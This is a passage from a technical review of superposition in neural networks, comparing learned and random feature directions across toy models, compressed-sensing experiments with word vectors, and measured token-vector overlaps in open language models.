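Bhagat and colleagues removed the embedding and trained a single layer of 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which reproduced the original results. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. Other random matrices also produced a gain, and a symmetric one matched the original model almost exactly. The loss fell as the standard deviation of M's entries increased to about 0.03, then rose again. To test whether M merely helped training find a good way to compute the ReLUs, they continued training a network without M after first training it with M. Its loss went straight back to the naive level.

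A rough calculation shows how an extra job can lower the loss. Suppose one feature is active at a time and no neuron has a negative input weight. The layer then outputs zero for a negative input and Ax for a positive one, where A is a matrix of rank at most 50. The target for a positive input is (I + M)x. If M is zero, this target is equally strong in all 100 directions, and A can match only half of them. A nonzero M makes some directions stronger than others, so the neurons can match the 50 strongest. For a random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the loss from 0.083 to about 0.065 at best. The lower figure includes the error on negative inputs, where the layer outputs zero instead of Mx. That error grows with M and eventually outweighs the gain.

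The trained weights fit this account. The input weights were mostly non-negative, and the neurons' directions lay mostly in the subspace spanned by the 50 directions that I + M stretches most. The gain over the naive network therefore seems to come from selecting strong linear directions, much as the toy model gains by storing its most important features.

Bhagat and colleagues also built a network from M alone, without training. They factorised M approximately into two smaller matrices and used the one without negative entries for the input weights. This network beat the naive loss over a range of sizes of M, and its loss fell and then rose much as the trained network's did. But its loss stayed above the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse. Bhagat and colleagues plot both losses without giving a ratio, and say that they have not fully explained the trained network. The naive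 loss of 0.083 is exact only when M is zero, and they did not work out how well a naive network could do if it were adjusted for the mixing.

### A fourth-power loss

Without the residual stream, M is zero and the model has to compute ReLUs to do well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained this version with 100 features, 50 neurons and two active features on average. With the usual squared error loss, the model still learned half the features and ignored the rest. They then switched to the L⁴ loss, the average fourth power of the error.

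The L⁴ loss penalises concentrated errors more heavily than mean squared error does. If half the outputs are wrong by 1 and the rest are exact, the mean squared error is 0.5, the same as if every output were wrong by 0.71. The mean fourth power of the error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Under the L⁴ loss, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the features' squared errors divided by their mean. It was 0.031 under the L⁴ loss and 0.999 under squared error. A network that computes half the features perfectly and makes the same error on all the others has a coefficient of 1. Other exponents between 2.5 and 8 gave values from 0.028 to 0.046, so the even spread does not depend on using the fourth power. The coefficient does not show whether the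 errors are small, but the naive network's L⁴ loss was about 28 times as high as this network's.

The trained network gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond strongly to it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's weights to the neurons in its codeword average 0.34, and its weights to other neurons average −0.02, so the ReLU sets those other neurons to zero when only that feature is active. The output weights nearly match the best linear readout for these input weights. To check that the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons in another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the strongest output was then the feature whose codeword received the values.

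Restoring the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, without the residual stream, left the solution unchanged. The coefficient of variation was again 0.031, and the codeword lengths and the two typical weights were the same. This is expected because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so the neurons can recover every input. A stricter test put the 100 features into only 50 dimensions, so that the embedding was in superposition. The coefficient rose to 0.20, still far below the naive value. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, it was 0.06. The tests at these other sizes measured only the spread of the errors, not whether the network used codewords.

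### Trained codes and random codes

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks with random codewords to see how much the choice of codewords matters. Each network had only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. Some of the codes were balanced, so that every feature used five neurons and every neuron was used by ten features. In some, they also swapped connections to reduce the number of neurons that codewords shared. The table compares the L⁴ losses.

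| Network | L⁴ loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Balanced random code, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Trained network's codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random code, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Balanced random code | 1.67 |
| Random code | 1.90 |
| Naive network | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The random network's loss is twice the naive network's and equal to that of a network that always outputs zero. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not describe how they set the random network's output weights, so it may be a weak baseline. The random codes are a better test, but they also depend partly on training, because their format of a few strong connections per feature comes from the trained network.

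Once that format is in place, training adds much less. A loss ratio of 1.90 means errors only about 17 per cent larger, because the loss takes their fourth power. Balancing the code and reducing its overlaps, which requires no data, removes most of that difference. The remaining 12 per cent of the loss comes from the individual weights. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords have weaker input weights, and this accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the strong weights.

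Hänni and colleagues had proposed a similar design, in which each neuron reads a small random subset of the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the resemblance only suggestive, because the earlier design computes ANDs of binary features and theirs computes ReLUs of continuous ones. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, also found codewords. A small ReLU network trained to output sparse distributions over a large vocabulary gave each token a sparse binary code.

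The choice of loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained. With the best linear readout, the average interference was 1.0002 times the theoretical minimum under the L⁴ loss, which is as close as random directions come, and 19 to 32 times the minimum under squared error. Training under the L⁴ loss improved on random directions in the worst case, measured by how many active features a linear readout with a bias is guaranteed to handle, but this advantage shrank from 42 per cent in the narrowest networks to 18 per cent in the widest, which had 400 dimensions.

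## Recovery of real, correlated data from learned and random embeddings

On real data, learned directions can recover inputs that random directions of the same dimension cannot, because features that are active together are usually related. Word vectors trained on product reviews need about half as many dimensions as random vectors to recover the words of a film review, but they do worse than random vectors at recovering words picked at random. When a single layer has to read the features, training can make interference helpful, but a random embedding with its own fitted readout gets much of the same benefit if there is little noise.

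### Guarantees for inputs that never occur

The compressed-sensing guarantee for random directions covers every k-sparse input, so the number of dimensions it requires depends on how many combinations of features are possible. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20 words, but hardly any of them could be the words of a real text.

If only M sets of active features occur, the union bound has to cover only pairs of those sets. A random W then keeps the inputs apart with d of order k + ln M. For a fixed list of inputs, the required d doesn't depend on the number of active features either. If a million texts are written as vectors of word counts, a Gaussian W with about 330 dimensions has a 99 per cent chance of leaving every pair of texts at least 70 per cent as far apart as before, however long the texts and however large the vocabulary.

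So recovery from random directions also improves when there are few real inputs, but only if the decoder uses information about which inputs are possible. ℓ₁ minimisation doesn't use this information, and treats all sets of k features alike. Training can put the information into W instead, so that ℓ₁ minimisation succeeds on likely inputs but does worse on unlikely ones.

*Learning a Compressed Sensing Measurement Matrix via Gradient Unrolling* (Wu, Dimakis and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example. Its inputs have 100 features, but the five active ones are always among the first 20, which leaves 15,504 of about 75 million possible sets. In a 10-dimensional embedding trained on these inputs, the large entries of W were concentrated in the first 20 columns. A feature with a short column needs a large value to contribute much to h, so ℓ₁ minimisation rarely selects it. In effect, the decoder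 has to find five features among 20 instead of 100. This gain comes from selecting features and does not require any special arrangement of the 20 directions.

### Recovering the words of a text

Real text has a subtler structure, because almost any word can occur, but only alongside suitable other words. *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (Arora, Khodak and colleagues, 2018) tests whether word vectors exploit this structure. A text's bag of words is the vector x that counts how often each of the n vocabulary words occurs in it. If the columns of W are word vectors, then h = Wx is the sum of the vectors of all the words in the text. This sum is a common representation of a text and also a compressed measurement of its bag of words.

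Arora and colleagues drew 200 texts from each of two datasets used to test sentiment classifiers, and varied d from 50 to 1,600. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews, which are on average more than ten times as long. The learned embedding used Squared Norm (SN) vectors, which are related to GloVe vectors and were trained on Amazon product reviews. This kind of training gives similar vectors to words that often occur near each other. In the random embedding, every coordinate was +1/√d or −1/√d.

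ℓ₁ minimisation decoded both embeddings. It has no bias or other fitted numbers that could favour the learned one. The score was F1, which combines the share of returned words that were in the text with the share of the text's words that the decoder returned. On both collections, the learned vectors needed half as many dimensions as the random ones for near-perfect recovery.

This result does not follow from the standard guarantees. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh, 2019) gives a classical condition under which ℓ₁ minimisation is sure to recover a signal with k nonzero entries. It requires k to be below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the coherence, the largest overlap between any two vectors. Word vectors have high coherence because training pushes related words together. If the closest pair overlaps by 0.9, the condition covers only texts of a single word.

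The advantage of learned vectors depends on the inputs. In a control experiment at d = 200, Arora and colleagues compared 1,000 real texts with sets of randomly picked words. The learned vectors did better than random vectors on the real texts but worse on the random word sets, so they are not better spread out in general. In *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, a master's thesis based on the same experiments, Khodak (2018) calls their success a "local phenomenon" because it is limited to naturally occurring collections of words.

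The control may have changed how often words appear as well as which words appear together. If every vocabulary word was equally likely to be picked, the random sets contained far more rare words than real texts do. Drawing words independently but at their natural frequencies would separate the two effects. Without that test, some of the difference could come from how well training placed common and rare words.

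The size of the gain also depends on the training method. At d = 300, Arora and colleagues compared vectors from three methods and four sources of text. SN vectors were the most efficient. GloVe and word2vec matched random vectors on the short SST texts and beat them on the longer IMDB texts. Their vectors had to be scaled to length one to do this, so their advantage on IMDB must come from the directions. The advantage also disappeared when the features were pairs or triples of neighbouring words, each represented by the coordinate-by-coordinate product of its word vectors.

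### The choice of decoder

Simpler decoders recover words from learned vectors much less reliably. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly picks the word whose vector has the largest inner product with the unexplained part of h, then refits the values of all the words found so far. Arora and colleagues found that it worked poorly with learned vectors. A version that allows only non-negative counts did almost as well as ℓ₁ minimisation with SN vectors but still did poorly with GloVe.

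The first step of this algorithm compares h with each word's own vector, which is the tied readout. Khodak reports that the words with the largest inner products are not always the ones in the text. Some words in a text have a small or negative inner product with h, so a threshold readout would miss them, but ℓ₁ minimisation recovers them. The twofold saving in dimensions is therefore evidence about what h contains, but it does not show that one layer of a network could read out twice as much.

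Arora and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the sentiment of IMDB reviews from h. As d grew, accuracy with random vectors approached that of a classifier given the full bag of words. Learned vectors reached that accuracy at a much lower dimension and, for single words, slightly exceeded it. Better recovery can't explain the excess, because the full bag of words contains every count that h does. More likely, similar vectors let the classifier apply what it has learned about one word to related words. Khodak likewise warns that the recovery experiments do not prove anything about classification.

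### When ℓ₁ minimisation finds the right words

Whether the decoder finds a given set of words depends on a simple geometric condition. Word counts are never negative, so the decoder can look for the non-negative vector with the smallest sum among those that produce h. It recovers every text whose words form the set S if, and apart from degenerate cases only if, some vector a satisfies

a · wᵢ = 1 for every word i in S, and a · wⱼ < 1 for every other word j

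Arora and colleagues call this the supporting hyperplane property, because the points whose inner product with a is 1 form a hyperplane. The hyperplane contains the text's words, and all other words lie on the same side of it as the origin.

One direction of the proof is short. Since a · wᵢ is 1 for every word in the text, a · h equals the text's total word count. Suppose another non-negative vector x′ also gives h. Then a · h is also the sum of x′ⱼ(a · wⱼ) over all words, which is at most the sum of x′ⱼ, and strictly less if x′ includes a word outside S. Any x′ that includes such a word therefore has a larger sum than the true x, so it is not the minimizer. If x′ uses only words in S, it must equal the true x because the vectors of those words are linearly independent.

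The three colours in the plane satisfy this condition for red and green together. The vector a = (1, √3) has inner product 1 with both and −2 with blue, so the decoder recovers the mixture. No vector satisfies the condition for all three colours, because its inner products with them would have to add up to 3, but the three colour vectors add up to zero, so the inner products do too.

The condition allows high overlaps inside S. If the words of a text point in similar directions, a vector a along their shared direction has a large inner product with all of them and a small one with unrelated words. Slight adjustments to a can then make its inner product with each of the text's words exactly 1. If the words are unrelated, a must have inner product 1 with words in many separate clusters, while its inner product with every other member of those clusters stays below 1. Random vectors have no clusters,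 so every set is about equally difficult.

Arora and colleagues checked the condition on 500 texts from each collection, and the learned vectors satisfied it more often than random ones. They offer clustering as an intuition and leave a full explanation to later work. Clustering can't be the whole explanation, because ℓ₁ minimisation also recovers words whose vectors point away from those of the rest of the text.

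### Embeddings trained for recovery

Word vectors are trained to capture similarity, so their efficiency as measurements is a side effect. Wu and colleagues trained W specifically for ℓ₁ minimisation. The difficulty is that the output of ℓ₁ minimisation is the solution of an optimisation problem, which offers no easy way to calculate how a small change to W would affect it. They replaced the decoder during training with a fixed number of steps of the form

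x′ ← x′ − αₜ (I − WᵀW) sign(x′)

The sign function gives the direction that lowers the sum of absolute values fastest. If W has perpendicular rows of length one, multiplying by I − WᵀW removes the part of the step that would change Wx′, so x′ stays consistent with h after every step. Each step is simple enough for ordinary gradient training. After training, Wu and colleagues kept W and decoded with exact ℓ₁ minimisation, restricted to non-negative values.

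The experiments used three synthetic datasets and three real ones: employee records with nine categorical entries each, the labels of Wikipedia articles, and a collection of news text. The Wikipedia data had 30,938 possible labels, with about 19 active per article. Across the datasets, a random Gaussian matrix needed 1.1 to 3 times as many dimensions as the learned W for perfect recovery.

For the employee records, Wu and colleagues also paired the random matrix with a decoder that used the fact that each record has exactly one active value in each category. The learned W with ordinary ℓ₁ minimisation still needed only about half as many dimensions. A decoder that also used finer structure, such as which values in different categories tend to occur together, might narrow the gap further.

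The range of 1.1 to 3 also combines the effect of selecting which features to favour with the effect of arranging their directions, because Wu and colleagues let training choose the column lengths, while the Gaussian columns all had nearly the same length. In one synthetic dataset, the chance that feature i is active is proportional to 1/i, so an embedding can gain by favouring common features. Giving the random directions the learned column lengths would show how much of the gain comes from the learned directions.

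The decoder made an even larger difference than the embedding. Wu and colleagues tested two decoders with the same learned 120-dimensional W on the employee records, scaled to length one. Their trained step-by-step decoder left a root-mean-square error of 0.565, while exact ℓ₁ minimisation left about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero apart from rounding.

### Interference that reinforces the signal

A single layer can't run ℓ₁ minimisation, but correlations can help a tied readout in another way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that interference between correlated features can improve the readout rather than degrade it.

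The simplest case is two features that always have the same value x, stored in one dimension. If both have the weight 1/√2, then h = √2x, and the tied readout of each feature is

½x + ½x = x

Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference, and together they equal the feature's value exactly. Opposite weights, which work best for rare, independent features, would give h = 0 and lose both values.

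For many features, the corresponding solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the d perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Prieto and colleagues start from the known result that a linear autoencoder, the toy model without its ReLU, does exactly this. Once the bias has accounted for the average input, the best WᵀW is the projection onto the top d principal components. If all the data lie in the space spanned by these components, the projection leaves every input unchanged. The reading of feature i then equals xᵢ. Since the feature's own contribution is |wᵢ|²xᵢ, the interference must be

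(1 − |wᵢ|²) xᵢ

The interference is proportional to the signal and exactly makes up for what is missing, so PCA is the limiting case in which all interference is constructive.

Real data usually have some variance outside the top d components, which leaves errors in the readings. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of them, so a model can use constructive interference and filtering at the same time.

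Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the constructive solution. A model that relies on filtering needs a column of length near one for each stored feature, so its squared weights sum to about the number of stored features. In the PCA solution they sum to d, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of a projection onto d dimensions. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 with filtering and 200 with PCA.

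Prieto and colleagues first compared the two solutions on 12 synthetic features arranged in a cycle like the months, where neighbours tend to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model placed the features in a circle, as the linear model did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs instead. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can form antipodal pairs that are perpendicular to one another, which avoids all positive overlaps. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared.

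### The toy model trained on words

Their main experiment trained the toy model on real word statistics. They used the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input represented 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every vocabulary word that appeared in them. This gave about 1.6 million training samples with known features and real correlations between them.

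The word "Beatles" shows how interference can help. The model hardly reconstructs the word when it is the only one in the input. On real text, the model explains more than half of the word's variance, because related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, add to the model's output for "Beatles". The reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contain "Beatles". When the related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU keep its output low.

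In such cases the model reconstructs a word partly from its context. Interference from words such as "December" helped in the same share of samples containing "Christmas". When "Christmas" appeared alone, its output was only 0.2 instead of 1. The model can therefore fail to recover a word in an unusual context, just as the learned word vectors of Arora and colleagues failed on random sets of words.

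Training also gave the directions a shape that random directions would not have. Prieto and colleagues plotted the top two principal components of the 12 month vectors in a model with 1,000 dimensions, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. Twelve random directions plotted the same way would have about a one in 20 million chance of appearing in calendar order, read in either direction from any starting month. PCA of the month words in the data gives the same circle, so the shape comes from which months occur together. The arrangement also limits false positives. December adds to the reading of "Christmas", but when a text lists all the months, their contributions to that reading nearly cancel.

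Related words, such as sports, proper names and verbs, also formed clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and distinct again with 800 dimensions and weight decay. Different groups lost their structure at different embedding sizes. As the number of dimensions increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern.

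Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a second text collection and in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained the transformer to list all the words that had appeared so far in a text. This task is still close to the toy model's, so the result suggests, but does not establish, that the same mechanism produces such shapes in full language models.

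A model can place a word near related words yet recover it poorly. Words for which the model explained less than 30 per cent of the variance still formed meaningful clusters, but the model had not stored enough information to tell related words apart reliably.

Prieto and colleagues also measured how many words a linear decoder can recover from a model with 800 dimensions, counting a word as recovered if at least half the variance was explained. The 522 most frequent words passed with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear one. Apparently, more than half the vocabulary fell below the threshold with both decoders. Since 522 is less than 800, this count alone does not show that correlations let a linear decoder recover more words than there are dimensions.

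Circles can also appear without correlations in the input. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113, where the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and another to give the relative positions of American cities. No pair of numbers or cities occurred together more often than any other pair. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second stored the cities' coordinates in a form that a linear readout could turn into a map. Both had learned quantities their tasks required. Researchers therefore have to compare a circle in a trained network with the correlations in its data before attributing it to constructive interference.

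### Random directions on the same correlated data

Prieto and colleagues compared their ReLU model with a linear model, and trained both. A comparison with a frozen random embedding would show how much of the recovery depends on learned directions, and a calculation can partly answer that question.

Suppose all inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace, with r at most d. Each input is then x = Us, where the r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and s contains r coordinates. The activation vector is h = (WU)s. If W is Gaussian, the d-by-r matrix WU has linearly independent columns with probability one, so h determines s, and a fixed linear readout can recover every input exactly. In the example of two equal features, random weights of 0.9 and −0.4 make h half the shared value, so doubling h recovers both features.

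Without noise, a random embedding with a freely fitted readout therefore recovers such data as well as PCA. It also meets Prieto and colleagues' definition of linear superposition, which requires only overlapping directions and accurate recovery by a linear decoder. High linear recovery is therefore not evidence that training arranged the directions, although the order of the months is evidence of this.

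The tied readout does need learned directions. For random unit vectors, the expected squared interference in a reading is the sum of the squared values of the other active features, divided by d. It does not depend on which features these are, so "December" disturbs the reading of "Christmas" as much as any other word would. In a trained embedding, "December" can instead support the reading of "Christmas". But the next layer of a network has its own weights, so it does not have to use a tied readout.

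Noise gives learned directions another advantage. Suppose each coordinate of h has independent noise with variance τ², and both embeddings have squared weights that add up to d. The best embedding puts all its weight into the r dimensions that the data use, equally in each. Its total squared error, summed over all features, is r²τ²/d. For a Gaussian W with the best noise-free readout, the expected error is nrτ²/(d−r−1), so that

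random / learned = (n/r) · d/(d−r−1)

With 10,000 features, d = 1,000 embedding dimensions and data that fill a subspace of r = 500 dimensions, the random embedding has about 40 times the squared error of the learned one. A factor of 20 arises because only a twentieth of the random embedding's squared weight lies in that subspace. Scaling up the random W until its activation vectors are as large as the learned ones removes this factor. The remaining factor of 2 arises because random directions cover the subspace unevenly, and this factor grows without limit as r approaches d. The advantage of learning therefore depends heavily on whether the network has to keep its weights small or only its activations.

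Real data are only approximately low-dimensional, so some variance lies outside any small subspace. With the best linear readout and no noise, the expected error of a Gaussian W is at most (d−1)/(d−r−1) times the variance outside the top r principal components, for any r below d−1. If the variance of the jth component falls as 1/j², then at r = d/2 this factor is about 2 and the variance outside the top r components is about twice the error of PCA with d components. The random embedding's expected error is therefore at most about four times that of PCA. If all components have equal variance, the two errors are the same, as they are for independent features of equal variance.

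These estimates leave out the ReLU, which recovers most of the words that passed Prieto and colleagues' threshold. The direct test would be to freeze W at random values in their word model and train only the readout, as Chen and colleagues did with synthetic features. If the model still explained half the variance of "Beatles", the network would need to learn readout weights, but not feature directions, to use the context.

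## Overlaps measured in trained language models

Where published measurements allow a comparison, the directions in trained language models are less evenly spread than random ones. Token vectors in 45 open models overlap more than random vectors of the same dimension. For 40 other sets of directions from trained models, even the best linear readout has up to 20 per cent more interference than with random directions. Some of the excess comes from overlap between related words and concepts, a pattern that can't be detected from an average overlap.

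### Token vectors in 45 models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its embedding matrix gives each token a vector with d entries. Guha computed the overlaps between all pairs of token vectors in 45 open models, with d ranging from 640 to 16,384. In most of the models, the overlaps clustered around zero, much as they do before training, when the vectors are random.

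Guha noticed that, compared with the random start, the overlaps were shifted slightly to the right of zero and their distribution had a longer tail on the right than on the left. Much of that tail came from variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Some tokens were the nearest neighbour of ten or more such variants. Tokens related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", overlapped less. He suggests that both lean towards a shared "animal" direction, but calls this speculative.

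Guha hypothesizes that token vectors can stand in for feature directions, because both lie in the same space and every layer reads that space through inner products. One difference is that the embedding matrix supplies only one token vector at each position in the text, so an overlap between "cat" and "Cat" doesn't add to the overlaps of other tokens, as it would if many features were active at once.

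### The claim that training packs more directions than chance

Guha estimates how much overlap a model tolerates between unrelated tokens by taking the mean of all its overlaps plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, this tolerance is 0.0645. He then put the tolerance into the formula he had fitted to the largest overlap in random sets, √(3.03 ln n / d), and solved for n:

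n = e^(4,096 × 0.0645² / 3.03) ≈ 277

The model has 32,000 token vectors, not 277, so Guha concluded that training had packed in far more nearly orthogonal directions than chance allows.

This conclusion depends on putting the tolerance into a formula for the largest overlap of any pair, even though the tolerance is defined to exclude the pairs with the largest overlaps. The same procedure would make even 32,000 random vectors appear to be packed far more densely than chance allows. In 4,096 dimensions, the overlaps of random vectors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so their tolerance is 0.031. About 12 million of the roughly half a billion pairs exceed it. With a tolerance of 0.031, the formula gives a limit of fewer than four vectors.

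A fair comparison applies the same estimator to both sets. This gives 0.0645 for the trained vectors, about twice the 0.031 for random ones, so the trained vectors overlap more. Guha does not make this comparison, but his table gives the tolerance and dimension of every model. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, using 2/√d as the random value.

| Model | d | Guha's tolerance | Random value | Ratio |
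|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |

Guha classifies 31 of the 45 models as nearly orthogonal. Their ratios range from 1.4 (Phi 2) to 4.5 (Llama 2 70B), with a median of 2.1.

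A high tolerance can come from a shifted mean or from a wide spread, but either one raises the mean-square overlap. If the overlaps have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their mean square is μ² + σ², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

μ² + σ² ≥ (μ + 2σ)² / 5

For Llama 2 7B, the mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.00083, which is 3.4 times the random value of 0.00024. The root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.029, while the largest overlap in Guha's optimised sets of this size is about 0.025, so the token vectors are far from tightly packed. By the same calculation, the mean-square overlap is at least 1.5 times the random value in all 31 models.

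Pairs of related tokens probably account for only part of this excess. In a random set of this size, the squared overlaps of one vector with all the others add up to about 7.8. In Llama 2 7B, they add up to at least 26.6 on average. To explain the difference, every token would need about 75 related tokens with an overlap of 0.5. The token vectors may also use some of the 4,096 dimensions much more than others, since random vectors confined to about 1,200 dimensions would have the same mean-square overlap.

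Guha found that the wider models among these 31 had lower tolerances. Random vectors follow the same trend, with a tolerance of 0.044 in 2,048 dimensions and 0.022 in 8,192. He thought the lower tolerances in wider models might mean that they favour reliable features over a larger number of features, but he also mentioned other explanations, including a limit on how many features are useful. Relative to random vectors, the wider models overlap more, with a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7 for the four models with at most 2,560 dimensions and between 2.0 and 4.5 for the seven with at least 7,168.

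Guha finally used the tolerance to estimate how many directions each model has room for. The formula fitted to optimised sets gave about 40 million for Llama 2 7B. He describes this as an upper limit on what could fit, useful mainly for comparing models. The absolute number is very uncertain, because it comes from the four-parameter version of the formula and the one-parameter version gives about two billion.

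The capacity estimate also rises as the token vectors overlap more, because it uses their overlap as the allowed limit, and a better arrangement could fit more directions within that limit. A high estimate therefore doesn't show that training arranged the existing vectors well. Of the 31 models, Llama 2 70B has the overlap that most exceeds chance and also the highest estimated capacity, at 8 × 10¹⁵ directions.

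### Models with large overlaps throughout

The other 14 models have tolerances above 0.2, and none of the 45 falls between 0.1 and 0.2. The average overlap in this group is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so most pairs of tokens are far from orthogonal. These models tend to be narrower, and nearly all reuse the embedding matrix as the output matrix, which converts the final activation vector into a score for each possible next token.

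When a model has separate matrices, the two vectors for the same token are largely orthogonal. Guha suggests that using one matrix for both purposes discourages near-orthogonality. This can't be the whole explanation, because a few models with a shared matrix have nearly orthogonal vectors and some with separate matrices do not.

He takes the high average overlaps as the clearest evidence that these models don't use superposition in their embeddings, while leaving open whether they use it elsewhere. However, vectors can also overlap strongly because they all contain the same component. Suppose each token's vector is c + uᵢ, where c is the same for all tokens. For a final activation vector h, the score of token i is

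h · c + h · uᵢ

The first term is the same for all tokens. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the same result when every score changes by the same amount, so c doesn't affect the prediction. But c can still make every pair of vectors overlap heavily. Subtracting the average token vector and measuring the overlaps again would show how much of the original overlap comes from a shared component like c.

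### Overlaps in models of different widths

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Liu, Liu and Gore, connects overlaps to how a model's loss falls as its width grows. They first trained toy models whose features differed in frequency. The amount of superposition in these models depended partly on weight decay, an optimiser setting that they varied to control it. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the columns of W, which leaves rare features unstored. A reversed version pulls every column towards length one, so the model represents all the features.

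When the models represented all features, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 10,240 features in 8 to 1,024 dimensions, Liu and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions. When the models stored only the most frequent features, the loss instead depended on the total frequency of the features left out.

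In the models that represented every feature, the most frequent features had columns longer than one. There were about d²/2 of these features, or n if that was smaller, and their mean-square overlap was close to the Welch bound, the smallest possible value. The other features had shorter columns and larger overlaps. In some models their mean-square overlap was close to 1, which means that these rarer features shared almost the same direction.

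Being close to the Welch bound is weak evidence of a learned arrangement, because random directions can also come close. For 800 random directions in 40 dimensions, the expected mean-square overlap is only about 5 per cent above the bound. Liu and colleagues also compared the variance of the absolute overlaps, which is a more sensitive measure. This variance is zero in an equiangular tight frame, where all overlaps have the same size. Among the frequent features, it was usually well below the value for random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore describe this part of the learned embedding as similar to an equiangular tight frame.

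When some features were much more frequent than others, the variance was sometimes higher than in a random set. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training gives the most frequent features more room. Training therefore arranged the directions in these toy models differently from chance, although the mean-square overlap was close to that of random directions.

Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured the output matrices of the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They concluded that the models were in strong superposition because every token had a vector of substantial length and there were many more tokens than dimensions. The mean-square overlap fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

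Random vectors have an expected mean-square overlap of exactly 1/d, so untrained output matrices would follow the same trend. Liu and colleagues attribute the trend to general geometry. They did not repeat their variance comparison with random vectors for the language models.

A model family could also follow the 1/d trend while its mean-square overlaps were about twenty times those of random vectors. Guha's strongly overlapping group includes Qwen2.5 models with 896, 1,536 and 2,048 dimensions. The Cauchy–Schwarz calculation gives lower bounds of 0.026, 0.014 and 0.009 for the mean-square overlaps of their token vectors, or 23, 21 and 18 times the 1/d expected for random vectors. The same bounds apply to their output matrices if the three models reuse their embedding matrix for output, as nearly all models in that group do.

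The loss of the four families also fell with width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The fit allowed a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset, because some uncertainty in language remains however wide the model is. To explain the exponent, Liu and colleagues consider a final activation vector that points exactly along the output vector wᵢ of the correct token. The loss is then

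ln(1 + the sum over j ≠ i of e^(wᵢ·wⱼ/|wᵢ| − |wᵢ|))

When the overlaps are small, the part that depends on width is approximately

½ e^(−|wᵢ|) × the sum over j ≠ i of (wᵢ·wⱼ/|wᵢ|)²

The lengths of the output vectors hardly change with width, so this part falls as 1/d, in proportion to the mean-square overlap. The argument explains how limited width could raise the loss, but it doesn't require a learned arrangement, because random output vectors would give the same rate. The fit also doesn't isolate this effect, since deeper networks tend to be wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss.

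Their expansion also contains a term in which the overlaps are not squared. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, their positive and negative overlaps would cancel in this term. In language, however, several tokens can often follow the same context. Both "cats" and "dogs" are plausible after "I like", so training tends to pull their output vectors together. This pushes the overlaps between related tokens toward positive values, an effect that is absent in random vectors.

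### Differences between features that an average hides

Borobia and colleagues made the most direct comparison with random directions. They compared each of 40 matrices from trained models with a random set of the same n and d. Of these matrices, 24 were decoders from sparse autoencoders, whose columns are candidate feature directions. The other 16 came from the language model LFM2.5-350M, and each of their columns is the direction that one neuron writes to. The 40 matrices had 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension.

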